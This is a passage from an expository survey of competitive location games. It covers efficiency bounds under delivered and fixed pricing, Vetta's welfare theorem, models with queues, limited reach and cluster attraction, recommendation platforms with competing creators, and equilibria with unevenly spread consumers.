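*Finding all pure strategy Nash equilibria in a planar location game* (Díaz-Báñez, Heredia and colleagues, 2011) gives an algorithm for finding every equilibrium of two firms in the plane. A straight line separates the firms' catchments, and at equilibrium each firm must be at a 1-median of the consumers on its side. The algorithm tries every way of dividing the consumers with a line, finds the 1-median on each side and discards any pair of locations from which a firm would gain by moving. For N consumers,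 the running time grows at most like N⁵. Finding every equilibrium is useful because some are worse than the planner's placement.

### Equilibria with too much travel

Suppose four equally large towns are at kilometres 0, 8, 12 and 22 of a road, and two firms use delivered pricing. A planner would put the firms at 8 and 22, so that deliveries to one resident of each town cover 12 kilometres in total. With firms at 0 and 12, the total is 14. Both firms would have to move to reach the optimum, but neither would gain by moving alone, because the total would rise to at least 16 if the firm at 0 moved to another town and to 18 if the firm at 12 did.

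Eleftheriou and Michelacakis study firms with different production costs on a line. They state that equilibrium locations are always socially optimal, however consumers are distributed, but the four-town example shows that this is too strong. Their proof shows that a small move changes a firm's profit and the social cost by equal and opposite amounts. Both therefore stop changing at the same placements, but such a placement may be only a local minimum of the social cost, as in the example. Although their model spreads consumers continuously along the line, replacing each town with a very short stretch of housing would give the same result. They also prove that there is a unique equilibrium for a wide range of production costs when consumers are evenly spread.

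The result on public ownership still holds after the correction if it is limited to equilibria. A partly public firm might maximise a weighted average of its own profit and social welfare. Given its rivals' locations, both are highest where the social cost is lowest, so privatising the firm doesn't change its best location.

Under delivered pricing with equal costs, the price of anarchy is at most 5. A placement is an equilibrium exactly when moving any one facility can't reduce total travel, and a k-median local search that moves one facility at a time stops under the same condition. *Local search heuristics for k-median and facility location problems* proves that total travel is then at most five times the optimum. *Price of Anarchy, Locality Gap, and a Network Service Provider Game* (Devanur, Garg and colleagues, 2005) uses a similar link with local search to bound the price of anarchy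 in a game between network providers.

At a fixed price, the ratio has no such limit. In the earlier example of two towns four kilometres apart, both firms choose the middle house and the ratio is about 1,000. Under delivered pricing, the firms would locate in different towns.

### Vetta's theorem

Vetta (2002), in *Nash Equilibria in Competitive Societies*, proved a guarantee about welfare instead of travel. Each consumer now has a value for the good and buys only if the price is no higher than that value. Each firm has its own list of possible sites. Welfare is the total value to the consumers who buy, minus the cost of serving them. Prices cancel out because firms receive what consumers pay.

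The nearest firm charges the second-lowest delivery cost or the consumer's value, whichever is lower. Its profit is therefore the amount by which its presence increases welfare. The placement with the highest welfare is an equilibrium by the same argument as before, so the price of stability is 1. Vetta proved that every equilibrium has at least half the maximum welfare.

The proof depends on diminishing returns. Let W(S) be welfare when the facilities in a set S are open. A function is submodular if adding an item to a small set increases it by at least as much as adding the same item to a larger set that contains the small one. In symbols, if A is contained in B, then for any new site s

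$$W(A\cup\{s\})-W(A)\;\ge\;W(B\cup\{s\})-W(B).$$

Welfare has this property because a new facility helps a consumer only by as much as it improves on the best one already open. If the nearest open facility is 10 kilometres away, a new one at 3 kilometres saves the consumer 7 kilometres. If another facility is already open at 4 kilometres, the same new one saves only 1. Since no consumer gains more from a new facility when more facilities are already open, the total gain is no larger either. Opening another facility also never reduces welfare, because building costs are not counted.

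Now let X be the firms' sites in some equilibrium and O their sites in the best placement, where firm i is at oᵢ. Write X₋ᵢ for the equilibrium sites without firm i. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
W(O)-W(X)&\le W(X\cup O)-W(X)\\
&\le \sum_i\big[W(X\cup\{o_i\})-W(X)\big]\\
&\le \sum_i\big[W(X_{-i}\cup\{o_i\})-W(X_{-i})\big]\\
&\le \sum_i \pi_i(X)\;\le\;W(X).
\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because extra facilities can't reduce welfare. The second holds because, if the sites in O are opened one at a time on top of X, each adds no more welfare than it would if it were the only one added to X. The third holds because removing firm i's own facility before adding the new one can't reduce what the new one contributes.

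Each term in the third line is what firm i would earn if it moved from its equilibrium site to oᵢ. At equilibrium no firm gains by moving, so the term is at most firm i's current profit. Total profit can't exceed welfare because no consumer pays more than the good is worth to them. Together, these steps show that W(O) is at most 2W(X).

Equilibrium welfare can be as low as half the maximum. This happens, for example, with two towns of 1,000 people that are too far apart for a firm in one to serve the other. Everyone values the good at 1, and local delivery is free. Firm A has a possible site in each town, while firm B has one in the first town and another where nobody lives. If A is in the first town and B is at the empty site, A earns 1,000 and would earn the same in the second town. B earns nothing and would still earn nothing in the first town, because competition with A would reduce the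 price to zero. Neither firm gains by moving, so this is an equilibrium. Welfare is 1,000, but it would be 2,000 with B in the first town and A in the second.

The proof requires only that welfare is submodular and doesn't fall when a facility opens, that each firm's profit is at least the amount by which welfare would fall if it left, and that total profit is no greater than welfare. Games in which payoffs and welfare are related in this way are called valid utility games, and the same bound applies to them whether or not firms deliver.

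### Why a high welfare ratio can hide long journeys

Some fixed-price location games are also valid utility games. The price must be high enough that each firm's revenue is at least the travel it saves consumers, and low enough that everyone still buys. The example of two towns four kilometres apart meets these conditions if a visit to a shop is worth 10 kilometres of travel and the price is equivalent to 5. Both firms still locate at the middle house, so the 2,003 consumers travel 4,002 kilometres in total, compared with 4 under the planner's placement. The table shows the ratio of equilibrium welfare to maximum welfare for this value of a visit and two higher ones.

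| Value of a visit, in kilometres of travel | Welfare at equilibrium | Maximum welfare | Welfare ratio | Travel ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16,028 | 20,026 | 0.80 | about 1,000 |
| 100 | 196,298 | 200,296 | 0.98 | about 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,998,998 | 2,002,996 | 0.998 | about 1,000 |

The firms and consumers are in the same places in every row, and the loss is always 3,998 person-kilometres. Only the value of a visit changes. Raising it adds the same large amount to both welfare totals, which brings their ratio closer to 1.

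This also explains why Vetta's factor of 2 doesn't contradict Fournier and Scarsini's star, where the price of anarchy exceeds 2. Their price of anarchy is a ratio of travel distances, while Vetta's factor applies to welfare. If a visit is worth 100 kilometres of travel and the optimal average journey is 1 kilometre, maximum welfare is 99 per person. Vetta's theorem guarantees only 49.5, which allows an average journey of up to 50.5 kilometres. Under delivered pricing with equal costs, the local-search bound is much tighter here, limiting the average journey to 5 kilometres.

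The welfare ratio is useful for deciding whether a market is worth having, since it counts the benefit of serving people. The travel ratio, or the number of extra kilometres, is a better guide for choosing between sites when everyone will be served anyway, because the value of the visit is then the same in every option.

### Price-sensitive demand and rising production costs

The planner's placement is an equilibrium under delivered pricing partly because everyone buys the same amount at any price. If consumers buy less when the price rises, a firm's location affects how much its rival sells. Suppose two firms are at 1/4 and 3/4. The firm at 1/4 limits the price its rival can charge, so people at 3/4 pay 1/2. If the first firm moved to 0.3, they would pay 0.45 and buy more. Their gain would exceed their supplier's loss, but the firm that moved would get none of that gain.

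Each firm therefore has too little incentive to move towards its rival. *Constrained efficient locations under delivered pricing* finds that when demand depends on price and each firm charges a simple price per unit, the firms locate farther apart than a planner who can choose locations but not prices would place them. The planner's locations are an equilibrium again if each firm can charge every consumer the full value of each unit. Consumers then buy the efficient amount, so lower prices would bring no further social gain.

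A different problem arises when production costs rise more than in proportion to output. Gupta showed in 1994 that equilibrium locations may then not be optimal, and Pacheco's *Location choice under delivered pricing* attributes this result to a "strategic effect". By moving, a firm can change how much its rival produces. This changes the rival's cost of producing another unit, and so the prices the rival can offer. The first term in the profit formula then depends on the firm's own location. Pacheco attributes an earlier result by Hamilton, Thisse and Weskamp to inefficient prices instead.

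Price-sensitive demand also makes equilibria harder to find, because minimising the social cost may not give one. In *On the Existence and Computation of Nash Equilibrium in Network Competitive Location*, Pelegrín, Fernández and García (2023) let firms move in turn to their most profitable sites, using an optimisation program to find each move. They applied this method to 200 large test problems based on Spanish municipalities, with four forms of demand, and showed that it can find equilibria on networks and on finite lists of sites.

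### Competition in quantities

In some markets, firms decide how much to send to each place, and the price there adjusts until consumers buy the total. A distant firm can sell alongside a nearer one as long as the price covers its delivery cost. Each firm therefore delivers to some places that are closer to the other, so the total delivery distance is longer than necessary even if both firms are at the planner's sites.

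The locations change too. When demand at each address falls linearly with price, a firm earns most at the median of its own sales. If demand is strong enough for both firms to sell everywhere on an evenly populated street, both can be at the centre in equilibrium, as they are at a fixed price. If sales are nearly the same everywhere, goods then travel about twice as far as they would if the firms were at 1/4 and 3/4 and each supplied its own half.

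### Moving first

The argument for delivered pricing also requires firms to choose their locations at the same time, and Eleftheriou and Michelacakis explicitly exclude sequential decisions. On the two-firm street, suppose one firm builds at x, somewhere in the left half, before the other chooses. The second firm minimises the social cost given x, which puts it at (2 + x)/3. Substituting this into the first firm's profit gives

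$$\pi_1=\frac{(1-x)(1+5x)}{9},$$

which is highest at x = 0.4. The second firm then locates at 0.8. Total delivery distance is 0.14, 12% above the minimum. The first firm earns 0.2 instead of 0.1875, and the second earns 0.12.

The first firm gains because it can influence where its rival goes. It builds closer to the centre, which pushes the second firm towards the end of the street. Delivering to most consumers from there is expensive, so the first firm can charge more. The second firm has no such influence and still chooses the best location for society given the first firm's choice.

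### Chains with several outlets

Under delivered pricing, the planner's placement remains an equilibrium when the firms are chains. The price at each address depends on the nearest outlet of a rival chain, so a chain's profit equals the travel that all its outlets save together. A chain that can choose all its sites at once therefore minimises the social cost given its rivals' sites.

Mill pricing gives a different result, even on a ring, where firms with one outlet each choose the planner's even spacing. Kilani and de Palma studied chains on a ring with quadratic travel costs. A chain with two outlets facing a rival with one does best to put both at the same point, opposite the rival. Consumers are then no better served than if the chain had only one outlet. A second outlet near the rival would win customers but also lead to lower prices.

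Kilani and de Palma found two possible outcomes when two chains have two outlets each on a ring of length 1 with c = 1. If no outlet can move past a rival's, the four outlets can be evenly spaced, with the chains alternating. The price is then 1/16 and each chain earns 1/32. If the chains can put their outlets anywhere, each puts both outlets at one point, directly opposite the other chain. The price rises to 1/4 and each chain earns 1/8, four times as much. Consumers travel twice as far on average, because they have two places to shop instead of four.

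Kilani and de Palma also considered a rule that requires each chain to charge the same price at all its outlets. Chains then compete directly, which reduces their profits and leaves consumers better off.

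## When consumers do not simply use the nearest facility

Even when every firm charges the same price, people don't always use the nearest facility. Some drive past a crowded clinic to a quieter one, or past a single shoe shop to a mall, and some stay at home if everything is too far away. On a recommendation platform, software selects what each user sees. These departures from the nearest-facility rule change what a firm gains by moving. Most also change what the planner should aim for, so a ratio of 2 doesn't mean the same thing in every model.

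### Queues

Kohlberg added waiting time to the location game in 1983. In the version that Feldotto and colleagues study, a consumer's cost of using a facility is

$$(1-\alpha)\times\text{distance}+\alpha\times\text{the facility's share of the market},$$

where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on waiting. At α = 0 this is the ordinary location game. At α = 1 consumers care only about queues, so every location is equally good for a firm.

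Each consumer's best choice now depends on what other consumers do. For any placement of the firms, consumers settle into a pattern in which nobody gains by switching. This pattern determines each firm's share, but it isn't always best for consumers as a group. People who join a queue ignore the extra wait they cause others, so too many use the busy facilities. The ordinary location game doesn't have this inefficiency.

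The social cost now includes waiting. The planner still puts the k facilities at the midpoints of k equal pieces of the street, which minimises travel and equalises the queues. Travel then costs (1 − α)/(4k) and waiting costs α/k. Suppose instead that k is even and the firms stand in k/2 evenly spaced pairs, as in the worst equilibrium of the ordinary game. Travel doubles, but each firm still serves 1/k of the market, so waiting stays the same. The ratio of the two costs is

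$$\frac{(1-\alpha)/(2k)+\alpha/k}{(1-\alpha)/(4k)+\alpha/k}=\frac{2+2\alpha}{1+3\alpha}.$$

The ratio falls from 2 at α = 0 to 1.2 at α = 1/2 only because waiting, which is the same in both placements, makes up more of the total. People still walk twice as far as under the planner's placement.

With waiting costs, the pairs are no longer exactly in equilibrium. When α = 1/2 and four firms are placed two at 1/4 and two at 3/4, one of the firms at 1/4 can raise its share from 25% to 26.6% by moving to about 0.66. The firm left at 1/4 then attracts customers from both sides and its queue grows, so some of the people between the two firms prefer the one that moved. The planner's placement is less stable, because with the same α the firm at either end of the row can raise its share from 25% to 29.6% by moving inwards.

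Feldotto and colleagues proved that with four to ten firms, no firm in the paired placement can raise its sales more than 8.7% by moving, whatever the value of α. In simulations with up to 100 firms, the largest possible gain settled at about 8%. In the planner's placement with four firms, the largest possible gain falls from nearly 50% when queues hardly matter to 18% at α = 1/2 and 4% at α = 0.9. The general formulas for larger markets depend on the conjecture that the outermost firms always have the most to gain. The simulations support this conjecture, but it is unproved.

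Feldotto and colleagues argue that real firms don't relocate for a small gain, so near-equilibria predict behaviour better than exact ones. Whether an 8% gain is small depends on the cost of moving, which the model leaves out. Exact equilibria are also rare. Peters, Schröder and Vermeulen showed in 2018 that none exists with three or five firms, and that one exists with four or six only if consumers care enough about queues.

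Two firms that serve customers equally fast have an equilibrium at the centre, but if one is faster there is no equilibrium. The faster firm wants to share its rival's location, where it wins most of the customers. The slower firm wants to be elsewhere, so that some people will put up with its queue because it is close. For this case, *Rationalizable Behavior in the Hotelling Model with Waiting Costs* (van Sloun, 2025) uses a weaker condition than equilibrium. It repeatedly eliminates locations that aren't a best reply to any of the rival's remaining locations, which leaves only two.

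Suppose distance has full weight, and the waiting cost equals the firm's share at the faster firm and three times its share at the slower one. The two surviving locations are then 1/3 and 2/3. Total travel is 0.28 if both firms choose the same location and 0.17 if they choose different ones, compared with a minimum of 0.125. With waiting included, the social cost is 1.03 in the first case and 0.94 in the second, and a planner could reduce it to about 0.90. The theory doesn't predict which case will occur.

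### Limited reach

*Variations on the Hotelling-Downs Model* (Feldman, Fiat and Obraztsova, 2016) assumes that a firm attracts only consumers within a distance w/2, so its reach is a stretch of street of length w. Consumers within reach of several firms pick one at random, and those out of reach of every firm buy nothing. The paper defines the price of anarchy as the number of people served in the worst equilibrium divided by the largest number that k facilities could serve, so it is at most 1. The ratios below are the inverse, so larger numbers are worse, as with social cost.

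Limited reach can make two firms choose the planner's placement. If each firm reaches an interval of width w = 1/2, a firm at 1/4 reaches everyone from 0 to 1/2. If it moves towards a rival at 3/4, it loses people behind it and gains only people it must share with that rival. The only equilibrium has the firms at 1/4 and 3/4, which is also the 2-median placement. Feldman and colleagues proved that two firms on an evenly populated street always serve as many people as possible, whatever their reach.

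Three firms may leave some consumers unserved. Suppose w is 1/3 and the firms are at 1/6, 1/3 and 2/3, so nobody serves the last sixth of the street. The first two firms' ranges overlap, and each firm serves a quarter of the market. If either moved to 5/6, it would have the last sixth to itself but share another sixth with the firm at 2/3, so it would still serve a quarter. The placement is therefore an equilibrium, and five-sixths of consumers buy. A planner would place the firms at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6 and serve everyone, which is 1.2 times as many consumers. This ratio is the highest possible for three firms on an evenly populated street. The ratio is 1 if w is at most 1/4 or at least 1/2.

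If there are more than three firms and their combined reach, kw, is more than twice the length of the street, they serve everyone in every equilibrium. With that much combined reach, some consumer is within reach of at least three firms. The middle one of the three shares all its customers, so it serves at most w/2. Suppose there were a gap that no firm reached. A firm beside the gap can't overlap any other firm, because otherwise it would gain by moving into the gap. The middle firm could therefore move to cover part of the gap alone and share the rest of its reach with only one firm. It would then serve more than w/2, so the placement wouldn't be an equilibrium.

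In *Hotelling-Downs Model with Limited Attraction*, Shen and Wang prove that an equilibrium exists for any distribution of consumers, even when firms differ in reach. They give each consumer a score of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/c, where c is the number of firms whose reach includes that consumer. When a firm moves, its sales and the total score change by the same amount. No firm can gain by moving from a placement with the highest possible total score, so that placement is an equilibrium. The argument also works in two or more dimensions.

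Shen and Wang also proved that firms in equilibrium serve at least half as many people as a planner could. Their argument resembles Vetta's for valid utility games. If k more firms joined the equilibrium at the planner's sites, each would attract no more customers than one of the original firms already has, so the total served would at most double.

The ratio can come close to 2. Suppose a street has ten equal districts, with 10,000 people in the first and 1,000 in each of the others, and each of ten firms can reach a stretch of street exactly one district long. If all ten firms are in the middle of the first district, each serves 1,000 people. A firm would also serve 1,000 in any other district, so none gains by moving. Together the firms serve 10,000 people, while a planner would put one firm in each district and serve all 19,000, so the ratio is 1.9.

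A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee short journeys, since the benchmark measures how many people are served, not how far they travel. If w is 2, every firm can reach the whole street from anywhere on it, so every placement is an equilibrium and serves everyone. Placing two firms at one end would then give a ratio of 1, even though the average journey would be twice as long as with both at the centre.

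Feldman and colleagues also consider elections in which only the candidate with the most support gets anything. Two candidates may then take the same position and attract half as many voters as they could at separate positions, so the ratio is 2 when w is at most 1/2. For any fixed w below 1/2, the ratio stays above 1 by a fixed margin even as the number of candidates grows without limit. A candidate who attracts some neglected voters but still loses gains nothing, so candidates may have no reason to appeal to those voters.

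### Attraction to clusters

Shoppers who don't know exactly what they want may prefer a distant mall to a single shop nearby. Anshelevich and colleagues model this by dividing the distance to a site by the number of facilities there. A consumer is then willing to travel twice as far to a site with two shops as to a site with one. The social cost is the sum of these adjusted distances.

The minimum total cost is 1/(4k), as in the ordinary game, but many placements now achieve it. Suppose a site has n facilities and serves consumers with a total mass u. Their cost is lowest, at u²/(4n), when they live on a single stretch of street with the site in the middle. The sum over all sites reaches its minimum of 1/(4k) when each site's share of consumers equals its share of facilities. The planner can therefore spread the facilities out evenly, put them all at the centre, or place clusters of different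 sizes along the street, each in the middle of a stretch whose length is proportional to the cluster's size.

Putting all the facilities at the centre is also an equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1. A firm that leaves competes alone against the k − 1 firms still clustered there. With ten firms, the best it can do is move to 1/18, where it serves the first tenth of the street, the same share it had at the centre.

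Whether this outcome is efficient depends on whether one considers only travel or also the value of variety. With ten facilities at the centre, the average journey is a quarter of the street's length, ten times as long as under the k-median placement. In the model, the two placements are equally good because visitors to the centre have ten shops to choose from. If consumers valued variety less than they do in the model, putting all the facilities at the centre would no longer be optimal.

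Other equilibria are harder to analyse, because the consumers who use a cluster may not all live on one continuous stretch of road. Suppose a 17-kilometre road has ten shops at kilometre 6 and two at kilometre 14. Someone at kilometre 15 is 1 kilometre from the pair and 9 from the large cluster. The adjusted distances are 0.5 and 0.9, so this person uses the pair. For someone at kilometre 17, the adjusted distances are 1.5 and 1.1, so this person drives past the pair to the large cluster. Everyone beyond kilometre 16 does the same. Anshelevich and colleagues call such a detached stretch a "bubble", and show that bubbles can exist in equilibrium.

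They proved that the price of anarchy is at most 225/64, or about 3.52. The proof has three steps.

1. Each bubble lies just beyond a cluster that its residents pass. Suppose they used that cluster instead. This can't reduce their cost, because they had already chosen the cheapest option. The equilibrium therefore costs no more than it would if all these consumers used the cluster they pass.

2. At equilibrium, a bubble holds at most a quarter as many consumers as the cluster beside it serves. If it held more, a firm from the cluster would gain by moving to the edge of the bubble. So a cluster with n facilities and u consumers now accounts for at most 5u/4 consumers. Their cost is highest if the cluster is at one end of the stretch where they live, in which case it is

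$$\frac{(5u/4)^2}{2n}=\frac{25}{16}\times\frac{u^2}{2n}.$$

3. It remains to compare the sum of u²/(2n) over all clusters with the minimum cost. If every firm served 1/k of the market, the sum would be 1/(2k), twice the minimum. The shares can differ, but no firm can serve more than twice as many consumers as another, because the firm with fewer would join the other's cluster. The sum is largest when a third of the firms serve twice as many consumers as the rest. It is then 9/(16k), which is 9/4 times the minimum.

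Multiplying 25/16 by 9/4 gives an upper bound of 225/64. This is probably loose, because the worst cases in the different steps may not occur together. The most inefficient equilibrium that Anshelevich and colleagues found has two firms at 7/32 and two at 25/32, and its cost is 65/64 of the minimum. The price of anarchy is therefore between 1.016 and 3.52, and nobody yet knows whether it is above or below 2, the value for the ordinary game.

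The results also depend on how strongly clusters attract consumers. If consumers divide distance by n^p instead of n, then according to Anshelevich and colleagues an equilibrium always exists when p is above 1 but may not exist when p is below 1. They have not bounded the price of anarchy for values of p other than 1.

### Platforms that choose for the user

On a recommendation platform, the firms are creators who decide what kind of article or video to make. Users have different tastes, and distance measures how poorly an item matches a user's taste. If the platform always shows each user the closest item, the creators are playing the competitive location game. In 2023, Boutilier and colleagues likened the ideal arrangement of creators to a k-median placement. Unlike a town planner, a platform can change the rule that matches people to facilities.

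Ben-Porat and colleagues ask how a platform could use this power to move creators to the planner's placement. One way is to assign each creator a position and send users only to those who comply, which makes the planner's placement the only equilibrium. But creators may not comply, perhaps because they can't make the assigned content or have other motives. If nobody complies, the platform sends users to creators at random. With two creators at opposite ends of the range of tastes, the average distance between users and their recommended items would then be 1/2, compared with 1/4 if the platform showed each user the closest item.

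Ben-Porat and colleagues define the "intervention cost" as the largest such increase over all possible placements. It is 1/4 for two creators under the rule just described. It is zero for a platform that always shows the closest item, but competition on such a platform leads to a poor equilibrium.

Their alternative interferes less. The platform marks off the interval between each pair of neighbouring target positions. It sends users in an interval to the closest creator outside it, even if a creator inside is closer. With targets at 1/4 and 3/4, suppose the left-hand creator moves to 0.3. All the users between the targets now go to the rival at 3/4. The creator who moved keeps only those below 1/4, so its share falls from 50% to about 25%. (The full rule also sends a tiny fraction of users to a random creator in some cases.)

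This makes the planner's placement the only equilibrium. At equilibrium, no creator is inside the intervals, so every user gets the closest item. Users are worse off only if a creator departs from the plan. With creators at 0.3 and 3/4, for example, the average distance is 0.20, compared with 0.127 if each user got the closest item. Ben-Porat and colleagues proved that for any number of creators, the intervention cost is lower than under the rule that assigns positions.

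They also extended the rule to uneven distributions of tastes, where it again produces a single equilibrium. But the platform needs to know the distribution of tastes to choose the targets, and the results are for tastes that vary along a single dimension.

### Paying creators for satisfaction

A platform can also pay creators in proportion to how much users enjoy their content. *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies such a platform, which shows each user the K most relevant items. (K is separate from k, which is still the number of creators.) Relevance ranges from 0 to 1 and can depend on any number of features. A user's enjoyment of an item is its relevance plus a random term that the platform can't predict, and the user picks the item with the highest total. β measures the size of the random term.

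The measure of efficiency is welfare, the users' total enjoyment. Yao and colleagues proved that maximum welfare divided by equilibrium welfare is always less than

$$1+\frac1c,\qquad c=\frac{(b+1)\ln(b+K)}{(b+K)\,[\ln(b+K)-\ln K]},\qquad b=e^{1/\beta}-1 .$$

When K = 1, c is 1 and the bound is 2. For a given β, the bound falls slowly towards 1 as the list gets longer, at a rate of 1/log K. With 100 items, the bound is 1.19 for β = 0.5 and 1.54 for β = 0.1.

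The proof strengthens one step of Vetta's proof. If one creator left, users would choose something else from their lists, so welfare would fall by less than that creator's payoff. Yao and colleagues showed that a creator's payoff is at least c times the welfare the creator adds. The welfare lost at equilibrium is therefore at most the total payoff divided by c. Total payoff equals welfare in this model, which gives the bound.

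Even without a pure equilibrium, the bound applies to the average outcome when creators learn by trial and error, provided that no creator could have earned noticeably more in the long run by always making one type of content.

Part of the improvement from longer lists has nothing to do with what creators make. A user's expected enjoyment of a list is

$$\beta\,\ln\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{\sigma_i/\beta},$$

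where σᵢ is the relevance of item i. If every item has relevance 0, this is β ln K, because the user can still pick whichever item has the largest random term. If every item is a perfect match, it is 1 + β ln K. So even with the worst possible content, the welfare ratio can't exceed 1 + 1/(β ln K), which also approaches 1 at a rate of 1/log K. With 100 items and β = 0.5, this limit is 1.43. The theorem improves it to 1.19, but a ratio near 1 doesn't by itself show that creators are meeting users' tastes. A high value of a visit has the same effect on the welfare ratio for shops.

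Yao and colleagues describe their bound as tight and give examples with nearly as much loss. But the examples require K to be at most e^{1/(5β)}, and in that range their ratio stays at about 1.5 or higher when there are many creators. They don't show how quickly the worst loss falls for longer lists.

Paying creators by views can be much worse. Suppose 300 casual users get 0.01 from any general-interest video, and 100 enthusiasts get 1 from a specialist video and nothing from a general one. The platform shows each user one video. One creator can make only general videos, and the other can make either kind. If both make general videos, each gets 200 views and welfare is 3. A specialist video would raise welfare to 103, but it would get only 100 views, so the second creator makes a general one. If pay depended on enjoyment, the second creator would earn 100 from the specialist video and about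 1.5 from the general one, and would make the specialist video. Yao and colleagues proved that with pay by views, the welfare ratio has no upper limit when the platform shows one item or when the random term becomes negligible.

Pay for enjoyment gives creators a reason to match their existing users better, much as delivered pricing rewards firms for shorter deliveries.

### Simulated creators

Yao and colleagues also simulated the game. In one set of tests, half the users belonged to one large group and the rest to smaller groups, and each type of content appealed to only one group. The table shows the highest welfare ratio among ten random markets with five creators, alongside the theoretical bound.

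| Items shown (K) | Bound, β = 0.1 | Simulation, β = 0.1 | Bound, β = 0.5 | Simulation, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.72 | 2.00 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 1.89 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 1.84 | 1.42 | 1.52 | 1.02 |

With K = 5, every user sees the work of all five creators, and a large random term then makes almost any mix of content acceptable. This helps explain the figure of 1.02.

In a second set of tests, creators could also make safe content that everyone liked a little. Welfare losses were consistently smaller when pay depended on enjoyment than when it depended on views. The ratio could exceed 2 with pay by views, a random term of β = 0.1, two items shown and more than ten creators.

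A third test used film ratings from MovieLens, a public dataset, to estimate the tastes of 6,040 users. Each simulated creator could choose from 500 films and learned by trial and error which ones brought the highest reward. When creators tried a random film 10% of the time, with five items shown and β = 0.1, the welfare ratio was 1.10 for five creators and 1.02 for a hundred. The ratio for five creators was much worse, at 1.51, when they tried a random film only 0.3% of the time.

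The random term added only about 0.16 to each user's welfare in this test, so the low ratios mainly reflect how well the films suited users. But any film with a predicted rating of at least 4 out of 5 counted as a perfect match, which made users easy to satisfy. The optimum was also an approximation, so the true ratios may be somewhat higher. Even when welfare was close to the maximum, creators chose dramas, the most popular genre, more often than in the best arrangement. This imbalance shrank as the number of creators grew.

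## Many competitors and unevenly spread consumers

Fournier and Scarsini's limit of 2 for large markets applies to evenly spread consumers, but most places are more densely populated in the centre than on the outskirts. With uneven demand, a large market on a street usually has no pure equilibrium. In mixed equilibria, and in markets with a short list of permitted sites, firms come to be distributed like consumers, so an area with twice as many people gets about twice as many firms. A planner would put more facilities per person in sparsely populated areas.

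### Why uneven demand removes pure equilibria

Fournier (2016), in *General distribution of consumers in pure Hotelling games*, considers a street where consumer density at a distance x from the left end is 1 + εx. With three or more firms there is no equilibrium, however small the slope ε is.

A lone firm between two neighbours now always gains by moving right, because more people live at the right-hand end of its catchment than at the left. As on an evenly populated street, the firms nearest the ends must be paired and no three firms can share a point. All firms must therefore be in pairs, with equal numbers of consumers on the two sides of each pair. But more people live in the right half of the gap between two neighbouring pairs than in the left half, so each firm in the right-hand pair serves more people than each firm in the left-hand pair. A firm from the left-hand pair would then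 gain by moving just to the left of the right-hand pair, so there can be only one pair.

Osborne and Pitchik (1986), in *The Nature of Equilibrium in a Location Model*, restate Eaton and Lipsey's more general result that, if consumer density is continuous, a pure equilibrium requires the number of firms, k, to be at most twice the number of local peaks in the density. A town with a single centre therefore has no pure equilibrium with three or more firms. The limit does not restrict an evenly populated street, because every point on it counts as a peak.

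Fournier proved that any road network with enough firms still has an approximate equilibrium, a placement from which no firm can raise its sales by more than a chosen percentage by moving. Consumer density must stay between a positive minimum and some maximum, and it can't change abruptly along a road. The proof replaces the density with a step function, constructs an exact equilibrium for that function, and shows that little changes when the true density is restored. On a street where density rises by 10% from one end to the other, 66 firms are enough, by Fournier's formula, to keep every possible gain below 10% of a firm's sales.

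### Random locations follow the consumers

Osborne and Pitchik studied mixed equilibria in which all firms choose locations at random from the same distribution. Such an equilibrium exists for any continuous distribution of consumers on a street. They proved that, under some smoothness conditions, the firms' distribution approaches the consumers' distribution as the number of firms, k, grows.

To see why, let c(x) be the density of consumers and g(x) the density from which each firm draws its location. With many firms, the nearest rival on each side of a firm at x is on average 1/(k g(x)) away. The firm serves half of each gap, so its expected number of customers is about

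$$\frac{c(x)}{k\,g(x)} .$$

A firm will randomise only among locations with equal expected sales, so the ratio of c to g must be the same everywhere. Since both densities integrate to 1, they must be equal.

The theorem assumes that the consumers' cumulative distribution and the firms' equilibrium distributions are twice continuously differentiable, and that the firms' distributions converge to a smooth limit as k grows. Osborne and Pitchik did not prove that equilibria always have these properties, although they thought the assumptions could probably be relaxed. They also gave no rate of convergence.

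Osborne and Pitchik suggest that each firm might rely on its own imperfect market survey, so that its choice looks random to its rivals even though the firm doesn't deliberately randomise. Randomisation makes most sense when locations are hard to change, since otherwise a firm would move once it saw where the others were.

Three firms on an evenly populated street have no pure equilibrium, so mixed equilibria are used for the comparison with the planner. In the symmetric equilibrium, each firm picks a point at random between 1/4 and 3/4. Expected total travel is 0.1625, or 1.95 times the planner's 1/12. Osborne and Pitchik found another equilibrium in which one firm always locates at the centre, while the other two randomise between 5/24 and 19/24 and are most often near the ends of that range. Expected travel is 0.142, or 1.71 times the minimum. Having one firm always at the centre makes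 it less likely that all three end up close together.

Firms' locations match the distribution of consumers only in the limit, as the number of firms grows. Ewerhart (2015), in *Mixed Equilibrium in a Pure Location Game*, studied symmetric equilibria with four or more firms and found that firms tend to choose locations near the ends of their range too often to match that distribution.

### A fixed list of sites

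Many firms can choose only among a few shopping centres or vacant plots. In *Competing over a finite number of locations* (Núñez and Scarsini, 2016), each consumer has a strict ranking of a finite list of sites and goes to the highest-ranked site that has a firm. The rankings can reflect distance or anything else, but every site must be some consumers' first choice. Núñez and Scarsini proved that a pure equilibrium exists once there are enough firms, and that firms then occupy every site. As the number of firms grows, each site's share of firms approaches its share of first choices.

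With few firms there may be no equilibrium. Suppose 10% of consumers live in town A at kilometre 0, 15% in town B at kilometre 1 and 75% in town C at kilometre 10, and ten firms can locate only in these towns. If a town were empty, some firm would gain by moving there. If A or B had two or more firms, one of them would gain by moving to C. The only possible equilibrium therefore has one firm in A, one in B and eight in C. But the firm in A would gain by moving to B, because its old customers would follow it there and its share would rise from 10% to 12.5%.

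Núñez and Scarsini also give a formula for a sufficient number of firms, which comes to nine in this example. That is too low, because their proof ignores the customers who follow a lone firm to its new site. Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues give a correct threshold in *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (2026). If p is the share of consumers at the least popular first-choice site, a pure equilibrium always exists when k is at least 2/p, and no lower threshold works for every market. For the three towns, 2/p is 20, and twenty firms can settle with two in A, three in B and fifteen in C, each serving 5% of consumers.

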